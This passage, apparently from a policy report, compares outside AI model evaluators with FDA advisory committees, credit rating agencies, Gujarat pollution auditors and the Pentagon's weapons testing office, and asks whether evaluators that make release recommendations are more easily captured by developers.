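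Tidmarsh appeared to soften his position, and he resigned in November 2025 during an inquiry into his personal conduct. By July 2026, committees were voting on individual products again. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that one panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence that they were safe or worked. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had championed wider use. The week before, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that agency staff were worried about conflicts of interest on that panel.

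Later that month another committee voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, the cell therapy whose trial results Capricor and the FDA disagreed about. Its members decided that the company had not proved a benefit, according to *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026). In 2025 an FDA official had cancelled a planned meeting on the treatment before the agency first rejected it. The day after the deramiocel vote, the committee voted 10 to 3 for a melanoma drug that the FDA had already rejected twice.

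The FDA turned down deramiocel again in November. *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (pharmaphorum, 2026) attributes the decision to the advisers in its headline. But Wu (2026) reported in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* that the FDA had accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" that compromised the study's findings. A count of how often the FDA agrees with its advisers would include this decision whether or not their vote influenced it.

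In September the FDA (2026) started a national drive to recruit advisory committee members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work. That commitment may not last, because the agency keeps changing leaders. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time at the start of December, and some analysts expected the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

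### What AI evaluators could borrow

Drug approval and AI model release differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a negative vote favors the status quo, and officials who disagree have to approve the drug and sign their names to the decision. In most countries a frontier model needs no approval. A developer advised to delay can still launch the next day, as Anthropic could have done with the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. The FDA's record of waiting after negative votes is therefore a poor guide to how a developer would behave.

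The committees also advise an agency that, unlike an AI developer, doesn't earn money from the product under review, though the FDA may feel pressure from companies and patients. The law requires a company to provide substantial evidence that its drug works, so committee members can disagree about whether a trial meets that standard without having to invent one. An AI evaluator who recommends for or against release often has to choose a standard and then judge whether the model meets it.

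Drug advisers rarely run tests themselves. The company runs the trials, FDA staff check the analysis, and the committee judges what both have written. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more like the committee's work than METR's own tests of models are. An evaluator that runs the tests knows things about them that no committee could learn from a briefing document, but it may also be too attached to its own methods.

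The FDA's arrangement suggests a way to use both kinds of expert. The evaluator could report its findings, and a separate panel could question the evaluator and the developer and then vote on the release. That way, the evaluator would not have to oppose a launch by a company whose cooperation it needs. But the panel would have to work fast. The FDA gives at least 15 days' public notice of a meeting, which is longer than a light round of tests took at UK AISI. Much of the discussion would also have to be private if the evidence consisted of working attacks, whereas the FDA closed only two of the 409 drug meetings to the public.

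An AI evaluator could adopt some of the committee's practices with almost no extra effort. Its staff could write down their judgments separately before discussing them, and the report could say how many people held each view instead of giving one agreed verdict. The report could also answer the factual question and the release question separately, so that a reader who disagreed with the evaluator about acceptable risk could still use the factual answer.

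The aducanumab case also suggests that if a developer asks a panel whether a model's safeguards work, but then decides to release the model because it is too weak to be dangerous without them, the developer should have to ask the panel to review that reason too.

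## What happened when credit ratings were written into law?

The FDA's advisers cannot bind the agency, but American financial regulators wrote credit ratings into binding rules. These rules limited what banks, funds and insurers could own based on ratings published by a few private companies, which continued to call their ratings opinions.

### What a rating says, and who pays for it

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P and Fitch grade from AAA down to D, for default, and Moody's uses a similar scale. Grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative, or junk. In the terms used for AI evaluators, a rating is a risk judgment. It does not assess whether a bond is worth its price, since a junk bond can be a good purchase if it pays enough interest. In a notice printed beside their ratings, the agencies describe them as opinions,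 not recommendations to buy, hold or sell.

Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, repeat a colleague's observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let subscribers pass ratings on. By 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

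An issuer wants a high rating because it lowers the interest the issuer pays. The agencies said this wouldn't lead them to inflate ratings, because nobody would pay for a rating that investors didn't trust. In June 2007, just before the market for mortgage securities collapsed, a stock analyst reported S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues".

### How the opinion became a rule

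Regulators started using ratings during the Depression, when many banks held bonds of doubtful value and officials needed a quick way to sort them.

| Year | Regulator | What a rating decided |
|---|---|---|
| **1931** | Comptroller of the Currency | Whether a national bank could value a bond at what it had paid, or had to write it down |
| **1936** | Comptroller of the Currency | Whether a bank could buy the bond at all |
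| **1975** | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | How much capital a stockbroker had to hold against the bond |
| **1991** | SEC | Whether a money market fund could put more than a sliver of its assets into a short-term debt |

State insurance regulators also tied the capital that insurers must hold to the ratings of their bonds.

The 1975 rule mattered most because it forced the SEC to decide whose ratings counted. Otherwise a broker could have found an obliging firm to rate any bond AAA. The SEC created a class of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate banking committee in 2009 that regulation had given the agencies' judgments "the force of law", and that the new class became a barrier to new entrants. The class still had only three members at the end of 2000.

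None of these rules required the agencies to change what they wrote. Baa, the lowest investment grade on Moody's scale, meant the same to the agency's analysts in 1935 and 1937, but in 1937 it was also the lowest grade of bond a bank could buy.

### Partnoy's regulatory licences

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argued that the agencies had come to sell "regulatory licences" rather than information. An investment-grade rating lets an issuer sell to investors whom the law would otherwise bar from buying, and issuers will pay for that even if nobody believes the rating. The usual account is that an agency depends on its reputation and loses customers if it is often wrong. Partnoy, a law professor, thought this could not explain why the agencies had prospered in decades when their ratings seemed to add little to what investors could already learn from bond prices.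 On his account, an agency could lose its reputation and keep its business as long as regulators kept relying on its ratings.

This theory predicts that bond prices will move when a rating gains legal force, even if nobody has learned anything new about the borrower. A test came in February 2003, when the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, whose ratings investors could already read. The economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that borrowing costs then shifted in the direction of DBRS's ratings. If DBRS rated a company one step higher than the other agencies did, the company's cost of debt fell by about 0.39 percentage points. The effect was larger near the boundary between investment grade and junk, where the legal consequences are greatest.

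So the licence is worth money, but issuers are probably paying for more than the licence. John Moody published his first ratings in 1909, when no regulator used them. Ratings of ordinary companies also predict defaults, as Becker and Milbourn's figures below show. Partnoy's later and stronger claim, that ratings have little or no informational value, is hard to reconcile with that evidence.

Giving ratings legal force also makes downgrades more financially damaging. When an agency cuts a bond to junk, some regulated investors have to sell, and lenders whose contracts mention ratings can demand repayment. All three agencies rated the energy company Enron investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. In September 2008, downgrades of the insurer AIG entitled its trading partners to demand billions of dollars in collateral that it did not have. An agency that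 knows a downgrade will have these effects has a reason to wait for more evidence before issuing one, even if no client has asked it to.

The history of credit ratings suggests that AI evaluators can't stay out of release decisions just by choosing their words. The rating agencies never advised that a bond should not go on sale. They only judged its risk, and legislators and regulators attached legal consequences to those judgments. The same could happen to a bare finding. If a law let hospitals buy only models that complete fewer than half of the 30 hacking tasks in the opening example, hospitals could buy a model that completed 14 but not one that completed 15. The evaluator would then in effect be issuing permits and bans, even under a strict findings-only mandate.

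### Did payment by issuers inflate ratings?

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) tests whether the source of payment affects ratings by comparing the grades Moody's and S&P gave to corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers.

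Before S&P's switch, Moody's on average rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Afterwards S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. The rise is measured against Moody's grades, so a general improvement in the economy cannot explain it. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The average increase was a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the typical issuer $51,000 a year.

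Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same period and found that the agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies that investors paid. It interprets the higher ratings as better informed. This is plausible because, according to Becker and Milbourn, the agencies consider a company's confidential information only if the company is paying. METR takes no fees, but it similarly learns most about a model when the developer has agreed to cooperate.

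Charging investors for ratings doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. Investors who own a bond don't want its rating to fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that this preference can bias investor-paid ratings, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated.

### Did competition help?

Many American policymakers thought more competition would fix the problem. Becker and Milbourn tested this by following Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch's share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where Fitch had grown more.

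The established agencies' ratings got worse as Fitch gained market share. They rose, and became less closely related to bond yields. In one set of estimates, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, and competition reduced those profits, so they had less reason to be accurate.

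Becker and Milbourn ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, that issuers had shopped around for the most lenient agency. Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot escape a harsh rating from either. It is harder to rule out that Fitch happened to grow fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Becker and Milbourn ran several checks, including one that predicted Fitch's growth using only its position in 1995. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used a different correction for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence on government debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P and Moody's rated countries higher after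 Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS did.

Competition probably did not reliably improve credit ratings, and it may have harmed them. Having more AI evaluators would not by itself make any of them stricter.

### What judgment added to the model

The worst failures were in a newer product, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into layers, called tranches. Losses fall first on the bottom tranche, so the top one can be much safer than the pool as a whole. The larger the share of the pool that an agency rates AAA, the more the bank can sell to cautious investors.

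For *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang obtained one leading agency's data on 916 CDOs and compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model supported rating AAA with the share the agency approved. In a 2009 draft, they reported that 84 per cent of the agency's adjustments were upward and that the average adjustment raised the AAA share by 12.1 percentage points. For the CDOs the model assessed least favourably, it supported an average AAA share of 42.6 per cent, and the agency approved 69.4 per cent. On a $1 billion deal, that difference would turn $268 million of lower-grade debt into AAA. The agency added almost nothing to the AAA share of the CDOs the model assessed most favourably.

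Griffin and Tang checked whether these adjustments reflected things an analyst may know but the model ignores, such as a pool's experienced manager or insurance policy, and found that such explanations did not account for the pattern. The CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which is the opposite of what good judgment would produce. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies went beyond their models when a competitor was using more lenient assumptions, so competition was a likely motive.

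The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, found that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States held that grade. The Commission also found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) reports that 36,346 tranches were downgraded across structured finance in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated triple-A.

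Downgraded securities did not necessarily lose money, and losses varied widely. By 2013, AAA-rated private securities backed directly by home loans had lost only 2.3 per cent on average. CDOs built from other mortgage securities did far more damage and contributed to write-downs of $34.1 billion at Citigroup and $33.2 billion at AIG by October 2008.

Griffin and Tang's comparison is the best evidence in this history for a findings-only mandate, since the agency's ratings would have been more accurate if it had published only what its model produced. But the Commission also blamed the models, and complained that financial firms and rating agencies had let mathematics replace judgment in too many cases. These criticisms are compatible, because somebody at the agency had chosen the models' assumptions about house prices and how many borrowers would default at once. An AI evaluator that reported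 only its scores would likewise avoid drawing a conclusion more lenient than those scores justified, but its tests could still miss the danger.

### Rating your own advice

Banks designed CDOs with the rating in mind. Griffin and Tang explain that banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating and could change the deal until the top tranche reached AAA. Sometimes the agency's staff told them what to change, so the agency was rating a product it had helped design.

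The SEC (2008) proposed new rules for the agencies that June and later banned the practice. The ban, as in force in 2016, is broad (SEC, 2016). An agency may not rate a borrower or a security if the agency, or anyone associated with it, has made recommendations to the issuer, underwriter or sponsor about the "corporate or legal structure, assets, liabilities, or activities" involved.

The SEC treated conflicts of interest from giving advice more strictly than those from being paid. The SEC (2021) lets issuers pay for their own ratings if the agency discloses the conflict and follows written policies for managing it. But disclosure does not excuse an agency that advises on how to structure the securities it rates. A law firm's note on the new rule (Mondaq, 2009) explains that the SEC thought agencies that gave such advice were "in effect, rating their own work" and that nobody could manage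 the conflict effectively.

The SEC admitted that the boundary was hard to draw. An agency may still explain why a deal fell short, and a banker can work out what to do from a detailed enough explanation. If the same rule applied to the AI report in the opening example, the evaluator could write that the model had scanned outside networks in most attempts and that the safeguards had not stopped it, but could not write "block mass scanning" and then test the repaired model. Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to this.

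Current AI practice would often break such a rule, under which a rating agency that advises a client has to stop rating it. Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers for mitigation advice, and METR has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI and then assessed their later work.

There are reasons not to copy the ban in full for AI evaluators. A bank that asked how to reach AAA could often get the grade by rearranging the same loans, whereas a developer that asks how to stop an attack may end up with a safer product. The people who found the weakness also often have the best idea of how to fix it. Very few organisations can test frontier models, so if an evaluator had to choose between advising and retesting, there might be nobody competent to do the other job. A lighter version would allow the advice but have somebody else run the retest, with tasks that neither the adviser nor the developer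 had seen. The new tasks matter as much as the new tester, because a client can tune a product to a known test without any advice, as the banks did with their free software.

Another of the SEC's limits would be almost impossible to apply to AI evaluators. A rating agency may not issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its revenue in the previous year. An evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least eleven paying developers to comply, and only twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025.

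### Opinions in court

For decades, rating agencies argued in American courts that a rating was an opinion on a matter of public concern, with the same constitutional protection as a newspaper editorial. If a court agreed, a plaintiff had to show that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth, not just that it had been careless.

This defence has protected unwelcome warnings. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against a Colorado school district that had sued Moody's over an unfavourable comment on its bonds. Moody's had published the comment without being hired by the district. An AI evaluator would want the same protection if it tested a downloadable model without permission and called it dangerous.

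Courts have given rating agencies less protection when they worked closely with the seller and rated for a small audience. In 2009 a federal judge in New York let investors led by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank continue their suit against Moody's and S&P over an investment vehicle sold only to selected investors. The judge held that ratings for a private group did not have the protection given to public comment. The case settled in 2013, so no jury decided whether the agencies had misled anyone.

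The federal government took a different approach when it sued S&P in 2013. It argued that S&P had lied about how it produced its ratings by promising investors that business interests played no part. S&P replied that these promises were puffery, meaning vague boasts that no reasonable investor would rely on. The judge let the case continue. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged that it had considered its relationships with issuers when deciding whether to update a CDO model. In January 2017 Moody's settled similar claims for nearly $864 million, and the Justice Department said the company had failed to follow its own rating standards.

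It is doubtful that such sums deter anyone. Moody's paid a decade after it issued the ratings, and the payment was less than 40 per cent of its 2007 revenue. According to the summary in *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), critics of letting issuers pay for ratings argue that neither the fear of penalties nor that of losing a reputation is strong enough to counter the conflict of interest.

Evaluators can draw a useful distinction from these cases between their opinion and their account of how they reached it. It is difficult to prove that an opinion of "low risk" was dishonest, but much easier to prove that an evaluator misreported its testing hours, its funding or the developer's power to edit the text. METR's disclosures about what OpenAI and Anthropic could block therefore inform readers and also serve as a legal precaution.

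### Congress tries to undo it

One part of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required every federal agency to remove ratings from its rules and find another measure of creditworthiness. White had recommended this a year earlier. He wanted ratings to lose the force of law and bond investors, who are mostly professionals, to decide whose opinions were worth having.

The other part increased the agencies' liability. American law makes experts such as auditors liable for false statements that they have allowed a company to quote in the official documents for a new security. The SEC had exempted recognised rating agencies from this rule since the 1980s. Congress cancelled the exemption, so an agency that consented to being quoted would now face the same liability as other experts.

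Moody's, S&P and Fitch refused their consent. Most issuers could leave the rating out, but the SEC's own rules required sellers of many asset-backed securities, such as bundles of car loans, to disclose it, so those sellers could not lawfully include the rating or omit it. Ford's finance company asked the SEC for help, and one day after the president signed the Act, the SEC's staff said they would not take action against issuers that omitted ratings. The concession was supposed to last six months, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely.

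The agencies could win because the law still required their ratings. If regulators had removed the disclosure requirement first, the refusal would not have hurt the car lenders. A legislature could expect the same result if it made AI evaluators liable for their conclusions and also banned launches without such a conclusion, particularly because there are so few evaluators.

Regulators were slow to replace ratings in other rules. The SEC did not remove them from its rule on trading during securities offerings until 2023. Federal bank regulators told banks to analyze for themselves whether a borrower could repay, which suits a large bank better than a small one. Partnoy wrote in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) that the reforms had had little or no impact and that Moody's and S&P still dominated the market.

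Private contracts, which Congress had not changed, also kept ratings influential. Becker and Milbourn give an example from Lehman Brothers' bond index, which many funds followed. Before July 2005, the index classed a bond as junk if either Moody's or S&P did. Without any regulator's involvement, Lehman then began to count Fitch too and used the middle of the three grades. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was junk, Fitch's rating determined which funds would buy it.

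### Private ratings at insurance companies

Dodd-Frank's instruction applied to federal agencies, but the states regulate American insurers. The states' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, still converts most ratings into capital requirements. For a life insurer with $100 million in a single bond, the basic capital charge is about $2.2 million if the bond is rated BBB− and about $3.2 million if it is rated one step lower.

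Insurers have meanwhile moved into private loans, many of which carry "private letter ratings" that only the borrower and selected investors can see. The number of privately rated securities that American insurers reported rose from 2,850 in 2019 to 8,152 in 2023, and smaller agencies produced many of the ratings. When the association's analysts graded 109 of these securities, the private ratings were on average 2.7 steps higher than the analysts' own. The sample was small, and the association later removed the comparison from its website. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that smaller agencies might face commercial pressure to inflate such ratings.

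Since January 2026, the association's staff have had the power to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three or more steps. The regulators still use the agencies' ratings by default, but they have rebuilt some capacity to check them. Avoiding the expense of that capacity was one reason they had relied on the agencies.

Private ratings have legal consequences for insurers, but the people who might dispute them can't see the reasoning. If investors think a public bond's rating is too high, they can at least sell the bond, and its price will reflect their doubts. The American framework for frontier models resembles private ratings because its threshold is secret.

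### Where the comparison with AI fails

Rating agencies grade thousands of similar debts, and most of those debts have a date by which the borrower either pays or does not. Outsiders can therefore check the grades, though slowly, as Becker and Milbourn did. Nobody can check AI risk ratings by counting catastrophes from "low risk" and "very low risk" models. CDOs are a closer match to frontier AI models because they were new, complicated and had little historical data, and their ratings failed worst.

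AI evaluators also face different commercial pressures from credit rating agencies. Moody's gave its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010), and earned a fee for each. METR and UK AISI do not depend on developers' fees, and the leading developers release far fewer models in a year than Moody's rated in a day. An evaluator can still want developers to invite it back.

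Investors could lose money if ratings were inaccurate, even if many preferred a generous grade that let them hold riskier bonds with less capital. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model, by contrast, would fall on people who had never bought it or read a report about it. Those people are not the evaluator's customers, so an evaluator that was too lenient would not lose their business.

No regulator has yet given a private evaluator a status like the one the SEC gave Moody's in 1975. Developers in most countries can launch a model without an outside opinion, so evaluators cannot sell permission to launch. Even under the European Code of Practice, an outside evaluator's report is only evidence, and a favourable one does not entitle the developer to anything. American bank regulators in 1936 could also have treated ratings as one piece of evidence for an examiner to consider, but they chose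 a cut-off because it was quicker.

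## Would the power to recommend make evaluators easier to capture?

Credit ratings became more valuable to the companies seeking them once regulators gave the ratings legal force. Evaluators could similarly face more pressure over a release recommendation than over a score, because advice to delay can cost a developer months of sales.

The opposing argument is that an evaluator that reports only findings is easier to control. A government can ignore its scores or cut its budget without having to overrule a recommendation, and a developer can quote only the reassuring parts of the evaluator's report. Pressure would also shift to the choice of tests, where outsiders rarely see it.

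### When pressure pays

A little arithmetic shows how both claims can hold. Let V be what a developer gains if its model launches on time, and q the amount by which a bent report raises the chance of that. Let d be the chance that someone exposes the pressure, and C what exposure would cost the developer and the evaluator together. Pressure pays if

q × V > d × C

Suppose V is $50 million and C is $100 million. The values of q and d below are also invented.

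| What the developer tries to bend | Expected gain (q × V) | Expected cost (d × C) | Does pressure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A recommendation based on secret evidence** | 0.5 × $50m = $25m | 0.1 × $100m = $10m | Yes |
| **A recommendation based on results that others can check** | 0.5 × $50m = $25m | 0.4 × $100m = $40m | No |
| **A score that others can check** | 0.1 × $50m = $5m | 0.4 × $100m = $40m | No |
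| **The choice of tests behind that score** | 0.1 × $50m = $5m | 0.02 × $100m = $2m | Yes |

With these figures, a recommendation is worth five times as much to the developer as a score, but checking can still make it too risky to skew. Skewing the choice of tests is worthwhile for the developer even when the evaluator recommends nothing, because hardly anyone would notice, and it would be worth more if a recommendation depended on those tests. Limiting evaluators to reporting findings therefore reduces the reward for capture, but it doesn't stop developers from influencing the choice of tests, which is the easiest route to capture.

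The best-known account of who wins such contests is the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" it covers. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that people now identify the article with "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it. A few firms that each have a lot to gain can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. The firms can reward politicians with campaign money or, as ProMarket (2021) notes, with jobs after politics.

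According to another ProMarket article, Stigler's most famous line is an overstatement. Frontier AI still fits his description well, because a few developers have billions of dollars at stake, while the people a dangerous model might harm don't know they are the ones at risk.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to protect evaluators comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its water and air, and sent the readings to the state pollution board. The auditors also suggested pollution controls to the plants, but only the board decided on penalties.

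Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. This happened even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try something different. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

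- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, or back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

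Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the ordinary rules. For airborne particles, auditors there had reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. The false readings clustered just below the limit:

| Particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
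| **Ordinary rules** | 73% | 19% |
| **New rules** | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new rules cut that share by about 80 per cent. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement cannot have come from using better auditors.

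About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the difference, so the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This matches how the board enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases just above it. Accurate findings seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected someone to act on them.

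Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors too.

The experiment shows that auditors can become badly corrupted without the power to recommend penalties. Their readings could still lead to a penalty, and the plant that feared the penalty was paying them. No auditors in the experiment could recommend penalties, so it doesn't show whether that power would have made them less honest.

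The ordinary system also supports the claim that findings are easy to ignore. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry unsuccessfully asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them.

The clustering suggests a way to check AI evaluators. If a developer has to add expensive safeguards once a model completes 15 of 30 tasks, and one evaluator keeps reporting scores of 13 or 14, somebody should rerun its tests. But with only a few frontier models a year, telling such a pattern from chance would take a long time.

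### The Pentagon's weapons tester

In 1983, Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees tests of how weapons perform in realistic conditions. Senator Warren's office (2026) says the Senate backed creating the post by 91 votes to 5, after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars operational testing of a major weapon until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has approved the test plan in writing. The director's report must then give an opinion on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is "effective and suitable for combat". The Pentagon cannot decide on full production until the defence secretary and Congress have the report, but it may then go ahead even if the report is unfavourable.

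The director must do more than report findings but doesn't have to recommend whether to buy the weapon. The law also guards against selective quotation by requiring that Congress receive the same text as the defence secretary, who may attach comments but not edit it.

One of the first big disputes was over the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun. According to Time, the Pentagon had already paid $1.8 billion for 65 of them when it spent $54 million testing the gun in battlefield conditions. Jack Krings, the director, reported that the gun was "not operationally effective" as tested.

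The Army objected to the test. James Ambrose, its under secretary, told Stars and Stripes (1985) that a gun with a range of four kilometres could not hit helicopters hovering six kilometres away. He argued that Soviet pilots could not hit anything from that distance either, especially in the cloud and hills of Europe. But Pentagon officials had overruled the Army and made six kilometres the standard. The Army would have raised the same objection to a report without an opinion, because the choice of distance largely determined the result.

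Krings had judged whether the gun worked, but Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, decided whether to buy it, and he cancelled it in August 1985. He said it offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and was not worth the extra cost, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). The decision surprised the Army's leaders. The Army had wanted to finish building 263 guns because it had already spent most of the money for the third year of production, according to a recently retired general quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

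Forty years later, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office itself to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support, in a Department of Defense memo dated 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He later said they would let the armed services "go faster".

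Officials who spoke anonymously to CNN gave another reason for the decision. In late April the office had put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, on the list of programmes it would oversee (Bertrand, *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*). Sources told Albon that this was the final provocation after years of tension with the services (2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*). A Pentagon spokesman said the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". Another official disputed the argument about speed, saying that finding a fault early is cheaper and quicker than finding it late.

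The office now has less capacity, whichever explanation is right. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the memo, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) quotes two Democratic lawmakers who wrote that some of the dropped programmes "could enable the Golden Dome architecture". Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. Terrill reported in August 2026, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the office had taken all its public reports off its website.

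If the anonymous officials are right, the office was cut for planning to test Golden Dome, before it had any results to comment on, so a findings-only mandate would not have protected it. CAISI also had no say over releases, and it still had to stop publishing. If Hegseth's account is right, the cuts are weak evidence about capture, though they show how quickly a government can weaken a tester without changing its legal mandate. The law probably saved the office from abolition, since Hegseth kept the functions it required, but it did not specify how many staff were needed to perform them.

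### Access to the model

A developer can refuse an evaluator access or give it very little. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues, says that outside auditors typically get only the public interface and rarely see training data or code. The advocacy group fathomai says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the access an evaluator gets shapes its entire method. Confidentiality terms may also limit what the evaluator can publish.

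A findings-only mandate probably helps an evaluator get invited, although it did not preserve UK AISI's access in September. Once the evaluator has access, the mandate does not affect what the developer shows it. The mandate could do harm if the evaluator believes it forbids saying that the access was too poor to support a conclusion.

A legal right to test is the obvious remedy, but it needs enforcing. Although Gujarat could close plants that filed no audit, about three in ten still filed none in a given year, often claiming to be exempt. The European Commission's right to demand access to a model is too new to judge.

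The Pentagon's waiting rule is a useful alternative. Under a similar rule, a developer could launch against an evaluator's advice, but only after a regulator had received the evaluator's report. A developer that refused the evaluator access would then delay its own launch. The evaluator would need a deadline, or it could block a model by working slowly. The rule would also have to cover every way of releasing a model, because staff at the weapons office told GAO that the military services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests.

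### Payment and computing credits

Limiting evaluators to reporting findings would make almost no difference to how easily they are captured. Auditors in Gujarat skewed simple measurements in favor of the plants that paid them, and credit rating agencies gave bonds higher grades when the issuers paid.

The best-tested remedy also comes from Gujarat, where auditors were paid from a central pool and assigned at random, and their work was back-checked. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They doubted that higher pay alone would have helped, because without checks an auditor could pocket the money or return some of it to the client.

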